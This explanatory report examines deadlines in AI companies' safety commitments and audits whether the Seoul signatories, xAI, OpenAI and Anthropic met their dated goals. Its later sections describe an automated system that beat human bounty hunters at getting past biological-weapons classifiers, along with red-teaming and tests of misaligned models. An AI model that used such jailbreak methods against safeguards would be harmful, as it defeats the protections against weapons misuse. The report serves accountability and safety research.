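# Aggressive deadlines for AI safety commitments: do they speed up the work, and what does missing them cost?

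## What is a deadline in an AI safety commitment, and when is it aggressive?

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for safety work at SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The six companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026).

AI companies now attach dates to many of their safety promises, and some choose dates they know they may miss because they believe the pressure will get more done. To judge this practice, we need to know what a company promised and how likely it thought it was to deliver. Outsiders can't work out that likelihood from the date alone. For example, a company that promises on 3 December to hire an auditor within four weeks might need only a signature if it has been talking to audit firms since the autumn. If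 it is starting from nothing, it might find no firm free to take the work.

A dated commitment is a public statement that a company will finish a named piece of safety work by a calendar date. The term covers both firm and soft wording. In the White House statement, the six companies "committed to" the minimum standards but "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the same day. The accord behind both promises is voluntary, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

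### Safety frameworks

Many of these promises are part of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test for and limit severe risks from its models. The risks are mostly help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve describe safeguards for the models they release. Nine define capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection, and eight state conditions under which they would stop developing a model.

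Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It based the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as the number rises. The levels are loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-3 requires defences against people with modest resources who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic activated those defences in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer bases its recommendations for the industry on the levels.

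Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, gave several reasons for binding itself when no law required it to. It wanted a forcing function, which is an arrangement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. If a model cannot launch without certain safeguards, the people who want the launch also want the safeguards. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that lawmakers would later draw on it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also put the forcing function first among the original aims. He helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, so both accounts come from people with a stake in the policy.

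California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. A company can still largely decide what to promise in its framework, including whether to name any dates.

### Calendar dates and if-then commitments

The early frameworks relied mainly on if-then commitments, which set no calendar date but promise certain safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example. Suppose a model's advice could give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such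 advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it can do neither, it should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The due date here depends on AI progress, so nobody knows it in advance. A company can only guess how many years away the capability is and hire accordingly. It may also have to guess how long the safeguards will take. Karnofsky noted that nobody could guarantee a solution within any particular timeframe to jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules.

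Let *S* be the day the safeguards are ready, *D* a calendar date and *C* the day a model reaches the dangerous capability. A dated commitment requires *S* ≤ *D*, where everyone knows *D*. An if-then commitment requires *S* ≤ *C*, where *C* is unknown, but if the safeguards are late, the company can still comply by holding the model back until they are ready. Late safety work then delays a product, which gives the whole company a reason to hurry. Under an ordinary dated commitment, the models can ship even if the work is late, so any pressure to meet the date has to come from embarrassment, managers or an outside enforcer.

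People may not be able to tell when an if-then commitment has come due. Anthropic reported that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. One remedy is a buffer, which makes safeguards due when tests suggest the capability is close. Anthropic says it applied safeguards as a precaution in unclear cases.

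A calendar date such as 1 January 2027 is unambiguous, but it has no fixed relation to the danger, since the capability may come a year earlier or not at all. Companies can try to link the two by basing their dates on when they expect the capability to arrive. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated, non-binding safety goals, Anthropic (2026) expects to have met most of the goals by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, which it considers plausible "as soon as early 2027". The dates therefore rest in part on a forecast of *C*. If the forecast puts *C* too late, Anthropic could meet every date and still be unprepared.

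### Dates for documents and dates for results

Whether a deadline is aggressive depends as much on what is due as on the date. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026, and a broad hardening of its internal security by 1 July 2027. The proposal is a document, and Anthropic controls almost everything needed to produce it. The hardening requires many departments to finish a large number of separate improvements, and Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them. Procedural commitments, such as hiring an auditor or convening a committee, are more like the proposal, though they often need a second party to agree.

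Readers can check within a minute whether a company published a document on time, but judging its quality takes longer. A company short of time can always publish a thinner document. Some document deadlines are nearly impossible to miss. For example, Anthropic promised, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for a framework on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it had decided against one.

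When a deadline is for a result, the difficulty lies in testing whether it was met. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records a goal that the company's internal method for finding jailbreaks would match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. The standard was clear and set in advance, but Anthropic also judged whether it was met. A promise to withstand a class of attack is harder to verify, because attackers adapt. A system might defeat every attack that testers try before the deadline and fall to a new one the week after, and Anthropic declines to guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. A count of deadlines met therefore means little unless we know how many were for documents rather than results.

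### When a deadline is aggressive

A deadline is aggressive if the people setting it think, when they set it, that they have a substantial chance of missing it even with strong effort. A manager who sincerely expects to finish by June but finishes in October has made a bad forecast, not set an aggressive deadline. A deadline also doesn't become aggressive because nobody got round to the work.

In an invented example, three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each promise on 1 January that by 30 June an automated monitor will check every action their AI systems take on the company network.

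- Alder's monitor already covers nine-tenths of the network. Its engineers expect to need eight weeks for the rest, and their manager puts the chance of finishing on time at 95 percent. The date is slack.
- Birch has a design and the staff but has built nothing. Similar projects there took between five and eight months, and the manager thinks the chance is about even if the team drops most of its other work. The date is ambitious, and aggressive in the sense defined here.
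- Cedar must first replace equipment that its supplier will deliver in September. No amount of effort gets the monitor running by June, so the date is impossible.

Cedar's date differs in kind from Birch's. Extra work changes the odds of meeting the date at Birch, so a deadline could make a difference there, but at Cedar extra work changes nothing, and the staff will know it. The three public promises still look identical.

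Outsiders could tell a routine deadline from a risky one if companies published their odds of meeting each. Anthropic partly does this. It was "highly confident" that it would complete an internal report on data retention, due on 1 April 2026, and had "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak-finding goal, which it described as a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. Without numbers, one reader could take "moderate" to mean 55 percent and another 80 percent. But the labels still show which deadline is riskier, and Anthropic wrote them down before it knew the outcome.

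A company that sets aggressive deadlines and judges its odds well will miss some of them. If it sets ten goals and gives each a 60 percent chance, it should expect to meet six. The chance of meeting all ten, if the goals are independent, is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so a perfect record would suggest that the deadlines were easier than the company had claimed. Real goals are seldom independent because they often share staff and budget, and one emergency can cause the company to miss several at once.

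### How a deadline can end

Slippage is one of several kinds of failure. It means finishing after the announced date, or postponing that date before it arrives. Compliance means doing what the company promised, in the way and by the date it promised.

| Ending | What the company does | Slippage? | Compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Finishes the promised work by the date | No | Yes |
| Met late | Finishes the promised work after the date | Yes | No |
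| Moved beforehand | Announces a later date before the original one arrives | Yes | Not with the original date |
| Met after narrowing | Cuts the goal, then finishes what remains on time | No | Only with the smaller goal |
| Retired | Withdraws the goal | No | No, unless it had already done the work |
| Ignored | Lets the date pass and says nothing | Only if it finishes later | No |

Some real cases fit more than one row. Anthropic moved the first phase of a security research project from 15 May to 30 September 2026, announcing the change ten days before the original date. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of the project, but acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. Anthropic moved the deadline and then, on a strict reading, met it with a narrower project. A tally that recorded only "completed"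 would omit both the delay and the narrower scope.

Narrowing a commitment is the hardest outcome to spot from outside, because the company can truthfully announce success. Outsiders have to compare the original wording with the final report line by line. An ignored deadline leaves them even less evidence, since the company may have dropped the work or may only have failed to update the page.

### Compliance and credibility

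Credibility is how likely outsiders think a company is to keep its next promise, and regulators, customers and critics may each judge this differently. Compliance is whether the company has done what it promised, which an observer with enough information can determine.

A company can fail at compliance and keep its credibility. Suppose Birch announces in May that its monitor will be six weeks late, explains which part was difficult, and finishes on the new date. Birch broke its promise, but someone who watched this happen may trust its next date about as much as before, perhaps more, because they have seen that the company gives warning and finishes the job.

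A company can also lose credibility when it has arguably broken no rule. When Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, it dropped earlier if-then commitments that many readers had thought were firm. Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a living document, and if so, the revision was within the rules. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of the change, asked instead in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far Anthropic had broken promises or benefited from people who acted on them. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees privately describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is one person's recollection, and neither writer measured how many people lost trust. But readers who had heard the policy described that way expected Anthropic to keep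 to it, even though it included a revision clause.

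## Have AI companies met the safety deadlines they accepted?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Those without a safety framework agreed to publish one before the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That summit opened in Paris in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors technology companies, took 10 February as the due date.

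### Who published before the Paris summit

Four more companies signed later, which made twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained its additional names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, though those companies may have agreed earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the signatories and their documents, gives this picture for December 2025:

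| Status in December 2025 | Original sixteen | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

At most nine of the original sixteen signatories had published a finished framework by the deadline. xAI had only a draft, and the other six had nothing that METR accepts as a framework for severe risks. Of those six, IBM had summarised the AI governance practices it already followed, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Among the later signatories, Nvidia published last. An earlier edition of METR's list includes xAI's February draft but lists Nvidia as not yet having published, so Nvidia may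 have missed the deadline by a few weeks.

The Midas Project, which applied a stricter test, reported nine days after the deadline that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, both of which METR counts as having published frameworks. The number of companies that kept the promise is therefore ten if any published framework counts, or six if the framework must cover everything the company agreed to cover.

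METR counted twelve published policies in March 2025 and twelve again in December. None of the eight companies without a policy published one in between. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades seven of the Seoul signatories in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, five of the seven had published a policy, and Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not.

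The published frameworks vary widely in what they cover. METR looked for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, rules on how often to test, and conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include all nine. Nvidia's and Naver's include five, and Cohere's includes four. Cohere's policy deals mainly with risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs, but it still counts towards the twelve.

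A more demanding assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would score only 54 percent. The Seoul deadline produced documents, but many of the commitments in them were so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them.

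### xAI misses a second date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered the Paris deadline with an eight-page draft. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development" and did not explain how xAI would choose and carry out measures against the risks. xAI promised a finished version within three months, by 10 May 2025.

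xAI missed its deadline to publish a safety report, as The Midas Project pointed out. The company gave no official explanation, according to AIChief's *Elon Musk's xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report*, which summarizes reporting by the technology site TechCrunch.

Çelebi and the TechCrunch article quoted in 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* both mistakenly say that xAI released its draft at the Seoul summit in February. The Seoul summit was in May 2024, and the February 2025 summit was in Paris. The error obscures that xAI already owed a framework when it published the draft. By May 2025 it had missed two deadlines, one shared with fifteen other companies and one it had set for itself.

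In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still urged xAI to strengthen its "current draft safety framework". That month xAI released Grok 4, then its newest model, without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). xAI (2025) dated its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and 191 days after the Paris deadline.

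If xAI had met the May deadline, it would have had a finished policy about two months before it launched Grok 4. That might not have changed the launch, though. The August framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". It has six of METR's nine elements, but no conditions for halting development and no schedule for testing. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that xAI's thresholds were in effect non-binding, because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about whether to release the model.

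xAI has since rewritten the policy. At the end of December 2025 xAI (2025) replaced it with a framework that, by its own account, complies with California's law on frontier AI, and a further version by xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company also promised the team computing power, specifically "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

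OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both just left the company. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Kahn's article in Fortune makes a stronger claim, citing about six unnamed people who knew the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. They said it got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budgets. Most of the sources thought the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned. One said the shortage had been there from the start.

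These people said they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI had been making departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their equity if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The fear explains the sources' anonymity, but readers still can't check their claims. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him for his work and saying that OpenAI needed to keep increasing its safety efforts. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. As Kahn reports it, they did not explain the missing compute.

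Even people who could see OpenAI's accounts could have disagreed about whether it kept the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent.

- If the pledge meant 20 percent in every year, the team should have had 200 units a year.
- If it meant 20 percent in total, spread evenly, the team should have had 5 percent, or 50 units, a year.
- If OpenAI could deliver most of it in the fourth year, 10 or 20 units a year would have been enough at first.

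A team that got 20 units in its first year would have been badly short on the first reading and exactly on schedule on the last. The sources say the team never got close to 20 percent, but that shows that OpenAI fell short only on the first reading. The refused requests are better evidence against OpenAI, since a company that planned to make up the difference later would have had little reason to keep turning the team down. The pledge was also based on OpenAI's compute as of July 2023, so if that compute later doubled, the pledge would amount to 10 percent of the new total.

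The four years would have ended in July 2027, so OpenAI did not technically miss a deadline, but it closed the team 38 months early. The team had produced some research by then, including a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but Kahn's source said that a lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas. The distant deadline gave outsiders nothing to check in the meantime. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chips by the end of 2023, the team and the public would have known within six months whether it was keeping its word.

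### The White House commitments, which had almost no dates

In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and researching risks to society. The White House said the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately", but the text included almost no deadlines and no way to monitor progress.

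In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what the sixteen companies had done. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its public disclosures showed that it did what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used only what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6 percent), and the whole team settled the rest.

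The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues doubt that two extra months explain much of this gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to act. They think a more likely explanation is that the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

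The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage of the study gives the average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports are consistent with 17.) A zero could mean that a company has no programme to catch insiders who might steal a model, or that it has one but keeps it private to avoid helping thieves. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

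High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no such models and got the points automatically. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The scores therefore measure how much evidence of effort companies have published. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what counts as completion and require a progress report, for example after six months. Even an open-ended promise would then have one date that outsiders could check.

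We can't judge whether deadlines help by comparing the 53 percent White House score with the ten of sixteen companies that published a Seoul framework, because the two figures measure different things. A company needed only one document to count as a publisher under the Seoul commitments, while the White House score is based on public evidence on 30 points, some as vague as whether a company "empowers" its safety teams.

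### The July 2026 review

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds (WBUR, July 2026). Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. These pledges are if-then commitments, and the index did not set out to count missed calendar dates.

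For the index, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. It used public material and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. They graded against absolute standards, so every company could have done well, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, and no company scored above a C+.

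These grades are expert opinions about mostly public evidence. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The summary also makes the panel sound more united than the detailed findings do. It says "reviewers" judged that the retreat has undermined safety frameworks "across the board", but the detailed section attributes that judgement to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. All this casts little doubt on the basic finding, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework, but how much harm the changes did is a matter of judgement.

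The index also covers what companies did after publishing their Seoul frameworks. Anthropic told the institute that it had put most of its policy into operation, and the index describes Meta's policy the same way. It lists implementation as still in progress at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI two years after the Seoul summit.

### Documents, results and the effect of dates

| Promise | Date | Outcome | Explanation given |
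|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen companies, later twenty: publish a safety framework | 10 February 2025 | At most nine of the sixteen published a finished one on time; six had none by December 2025 | Mistral told Axios in 2026 that its customers can add their own safety controls, a reply to its low grade that did not mention the date |
| xAI: finish its draft framework | 10 May 2025 | Finished on 20 August 2025 | None, according to AIChief |
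| OpenAI: four years of Superalignment research, with 20 percent of secured compute | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024; unnamed sources say it never got the compute | OpenAI did not respond to Fortune; its leaders described a shift towards testing current models |
| Sixteen companies: eight White House commitments | Almost none | Public evidence for 53 percent of the indicators by the end of 2024 | Companies may have security reasons for silence, as Wang and colleagues note |
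| Four companies: pause at danger thresholds | When a model reaches the threshold | Weakened or dropped by June 2026 | Some point to competitors |

Companies did better at keeping promises to publish a document. Most of the original Seoul signatories published a framework, including, eventually, xAI. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute and a research result, and by most accounts it delivered little of the compute and disbanded the team before the result was due. Writing a framework takes a few people some weeks or months, while setting aside a fifth of a company's compute leaves less for its products.

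This comparison also makes promises to publish documents look better kept than other promises, because documents are easier to check. Outsiders learned about the Superalignment team's compute only because people inside the company talked to a reporter. Some companies may be keeping promises about security or staffing, and others may be breaking them, without outsiders being able to tell.

Some evidence suggests that the Seoul date made a difference. METR's first comparison of safety frameworks, in August 2024, covered three. By March 2025 METR counted twelve, and then the number stopped growing. A deadline could produce that pattern. But a company that meant to publish anyway would have had good reason to wait for the Paris summit, where governments and journalists would be paying attention. In that case, the summit changed only when the framework appeared.

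The companies that published may also be the ones that take such promises more seriously. Ten of the twenty Seoul signatories had also signed the White House commitments. The eight of them that published a Seoul framework had averaged about 68 percent on those commitments, and the two that didn't, IBM and Inflection AI, had averaged 45 percent. Two companies are too few to prove much, but the scores suggest that the companies that did more without a deadline were also the ones that met the Seoul deadline.

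A fair test of the deadline's effect would need similar companies that faced no deadline, and there are hardly any. Among Chinese developers, Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, but none of the three had a framework by June 2026. Signing made no visible difference there, perhaps because these companies look to Chinese regulators for guidance on safety. All the signatories also faced the same date, summit and news coverage, so the Seoul case is closer to one trial than to twenty independent ones.

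These cases show very little about aggressive deadlines. Neither xAI nor OpenAI published how likely it thought it was to meet its deadlines, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI tried hard to meet its 10 May 2025 deadline or forgot about it. Anthropic's record is more informative because Anthropic stated how confident it was of meeting some of its goals, but it is only one company.

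## What happened to the dated goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap?

Anthropic published its Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026 with eight goals, due between 1 April 2026 and 1 July 2027. By late November it had closed five, along with two research projects it added in April. Anthropic describes most of this work as completed and none as missed. Its record looks weaker when judged by the original dates and wording.

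### How the Roadmap works

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires the company to maintain a Roadmap with goals for security, safeguards against misuse, policy, and alignment (making sure the models themselves don't cause harm). Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable" but "not hard commitments". It can therefore miss a goal without breaking its policy, as long as it keeps a Roadmap and reports on its progress.

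Each goal has a target date and a description of the work, and many have a sentence on how confident Anthropic is. The company grades its own progress. It records changes in a dated log and keeps the old wording in an archive, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it later reported.

Anthropic reserves the right to change the goals, but it also pledges to "strive to avoid situations where we revise the goals in a less ambitious direction" because it "simply can't execute". The pledge covers only that reason, so Anthropic may still weaken a goal because its priorities changed or because it learned something. Outsiders will struggle to tell these reasons apart. For example, a company that moves engineers from one project to a more urgent one has changed its priorities, but it has also shown that it lacked the people to do both.

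Mowshowitz, who criticized version 3.0, concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers should treat the whole document as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time. But when a plan includes dates, people can still check whether they were met.

### The closed goals

The table lists every dated item that Anthropic has closed, based on its log and archive. The data-retention report and its follow-up appear separately because each had its own deadline.

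| Goal | First date | Stated confidence | Changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Recorded as done on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | High | None | Done 29 March |
| Set a new data-retention goal, or announce that there will be none | 11 May 2026 | None given | None | Announced on 5 May that there would be none |
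| Extreme-security study, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | None given | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", without the physical security work |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | None given | None | Published 10 June, declared fulfilled 8 July |
| Build a provable-inference prototype | 30 September 2026 | None given | Renamed after the deadline | "Broadly achieved" |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, with high confidence in some parts | One requirement reworded in July | Retired 19 October, with parts done less fully than intended |
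| Build world-class internal red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | None | Done 6 October 2026 |

The moonshot projects explore unusual ways of protecting Anthropic from the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic had until 1 April to choose one to three of them, begin work, and set further goals and timelines for each. It chose two. The log entry is dated 2 April, but Anthropic often logs work some time after finishing it, so the date is weak evidence that the launch was late.

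The data-retention report dealt with customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep. Such agreements protect sensitive information but make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic finished the report three days early and then had six weeks to publish a new goal or announce that it would not. Six days before that deadline, it announced that it would not. This met the detailed text of the original goal, which allowed Anthropic to set no new goals, although the summary had said that it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the analysis.

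### When did Anthropic publish the policy roadmap?

Anthropic met the policy goal three weeks early. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had published the document that day, and The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) gives the same date for the release. According to the log, Anthropic considered the goal fulfilled on 8 July, four weeks after publication and a week after the deadline, so someone scoring the Roadmap from the log alone would mark it late.

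Anthropic had promised proposals for managing the industry's risks "globally", but the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) has a narrower focus. It is mainly for the US federal government, though it encourages other countries to adapt the ideas. It proposes that large developers test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. It also sets out ways for a government to block or deter unsafe models.

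These are substantial proposals, and Anthropic also kept its promise to advocate for them. The American Bazaar reported that the company urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a rigorous federal law to replace them. The goal seems to have been met, though someone who puts more weight on the word "globally" might disagree.

### The red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's red-teaming goal was a method for finding jailbreaks, meant to match its whole bug bounty, which it finished 87 days early.

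Anthropic tested an automated system for getting past classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for dangerous content, in this case about biological weapons. The test used eight questions from bounties Anthropic had run between April and September, and three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

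This is the strongest result in the Roadmap, but it doesn't quite match the original test. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. Anthropic had also promised to compare the automated system's findings with those of all the participants "in aggregate". That differs from comparing the best single findings, because the system could find the most effective way past a classifier while people find ten less effective ones. Anthropic judges that the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate too, and it plans to publish a longer account.

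### The extreme-security study

One of the two moonshot projects was to work out how Anthropic would operate under extreme security and how much productivity it would lose. Anthropic planned to simulate isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security at very small scale.

When Anthropic moved phase 1 from May to September, it said it wanted to use the staff and resources for a broader security goal, "Leveling up across the board", which it expected to do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Anthropic had warned that it might lower the project's priority depending on what it found in phase 1, but it lowered the priority before finishing that phase.

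The change seems consistent with the pledge, because Anthropic gave a reason other than inability and kept the scope of the study. The new date was still within the six months Anthropic had originally allowed for answering the moonshots' main questions. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the team would have met the May deadline if it had kept its resources.

For twelve weeks the Roadmap's heading also gave the wrong date, 15 September, while the log gave 30 September. Anthropic corrected the heading on 29 July and called the error a typo. The May edition contains both dates, which supports that explanation. Without the log entry, the correction would have looked like a second delay.

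In October Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments, explored which systems would take longest to change, and listed the controls it would need. It had begun putting some of those controls into production but had not focused on the physical security ones, "in favor of other work".

The project included physical controls, but the deadline applied only to phase 1, which Anthropic defined as an inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On that narrower reading, Anthropic delivered about what it had promised by the revised date, and the working prototypes went further than phase 1 required. Anyone who expected the whole project by 30 September would consider it incomplete.

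By October, despite the delay and its doubts in May, Anthropic planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". At the end of November it said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### The provable-inference prototype

The other moonshot addressed a different threat. An attacker who gets into Anthropic's systems might secretly change a model after training, or swap it for another. Anthropic wanted a way of "reliably, provably" signing a model's outputs so that it could trace them to a specific set of weights. A prototype was due on 30 September. (Inference is the process of running a trained model to produce an answer.)

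Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It had also begun signing all its internal token traffic (tokens are the small pieces of text that models process). The signing had already caught one rare, harmless fault.

Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which is confusing because "broadly" suggests that something is missing. It also replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification", explaining that it wanted high assurance that nobody had tampered with the outputs and that there were several ways to get this.

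The new name matters because a check can be useful without being a proof. A signature can show that nobody altered a message after a machine signed it, but not, by itself, which model wrote it. The prototype is supposed to show which model did, but Anthropic does not explain in its log how strong that evidence is. If the check relies on trusting some of Anthropic's machines, an attacker who controls those machines might defeat it.

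Anthropic probably delivered a working prototype on time, but its verdict doesn't settle whether the prototype can prove anything, as the original wording required. In November, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page still listed a post called "Progress on provable inference for large language models", so the company had not entirely abandoned the old name or the narrower aim.

### The goal on Claude's Constitution

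In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic describes what kind of entity it wants Claude to be and which principles it hopes Claude will follow. The goal, due on 1 October, was to check more systematically that Anthropic's training and its models' behaviour matched the constitution. The goal had several parts, with different outcomes.

- **Keeping the public text up to date.** Anthropic says it did this, but it had changed the requirement in July. The original goal gave it 90 days after a relevant internal update. The new wording gives it 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the update. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 March and deployed such a model on 1 July, the public version would have been due on 30 May under the old wording and on 29 September under the new. Anthropic called the change a clarification.
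- **Checking the training data.** Anthropic reviewed a sample of the data and rewards that shape Claude's behaviour late in training. It found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped doing this routinely. A later check also found nothing.
- **Assessing the models.** Anthropic measured alignment with the Constitution in every model it assessed. It also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in all its recent reports on new models.
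- **Testing its own safety arguments.** Researchers can do this by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether their methods catch it. Anthropic did some of this work, but "not as extensively as we had intended".

The second part shows why missing a goal can be reasonable. A team that keeps running a useless check to satisfy a roadmap wastes time it could spend on safety. But two samples without a problem do not show that the check would never find one, and Anthropic has not said how large the samples were.

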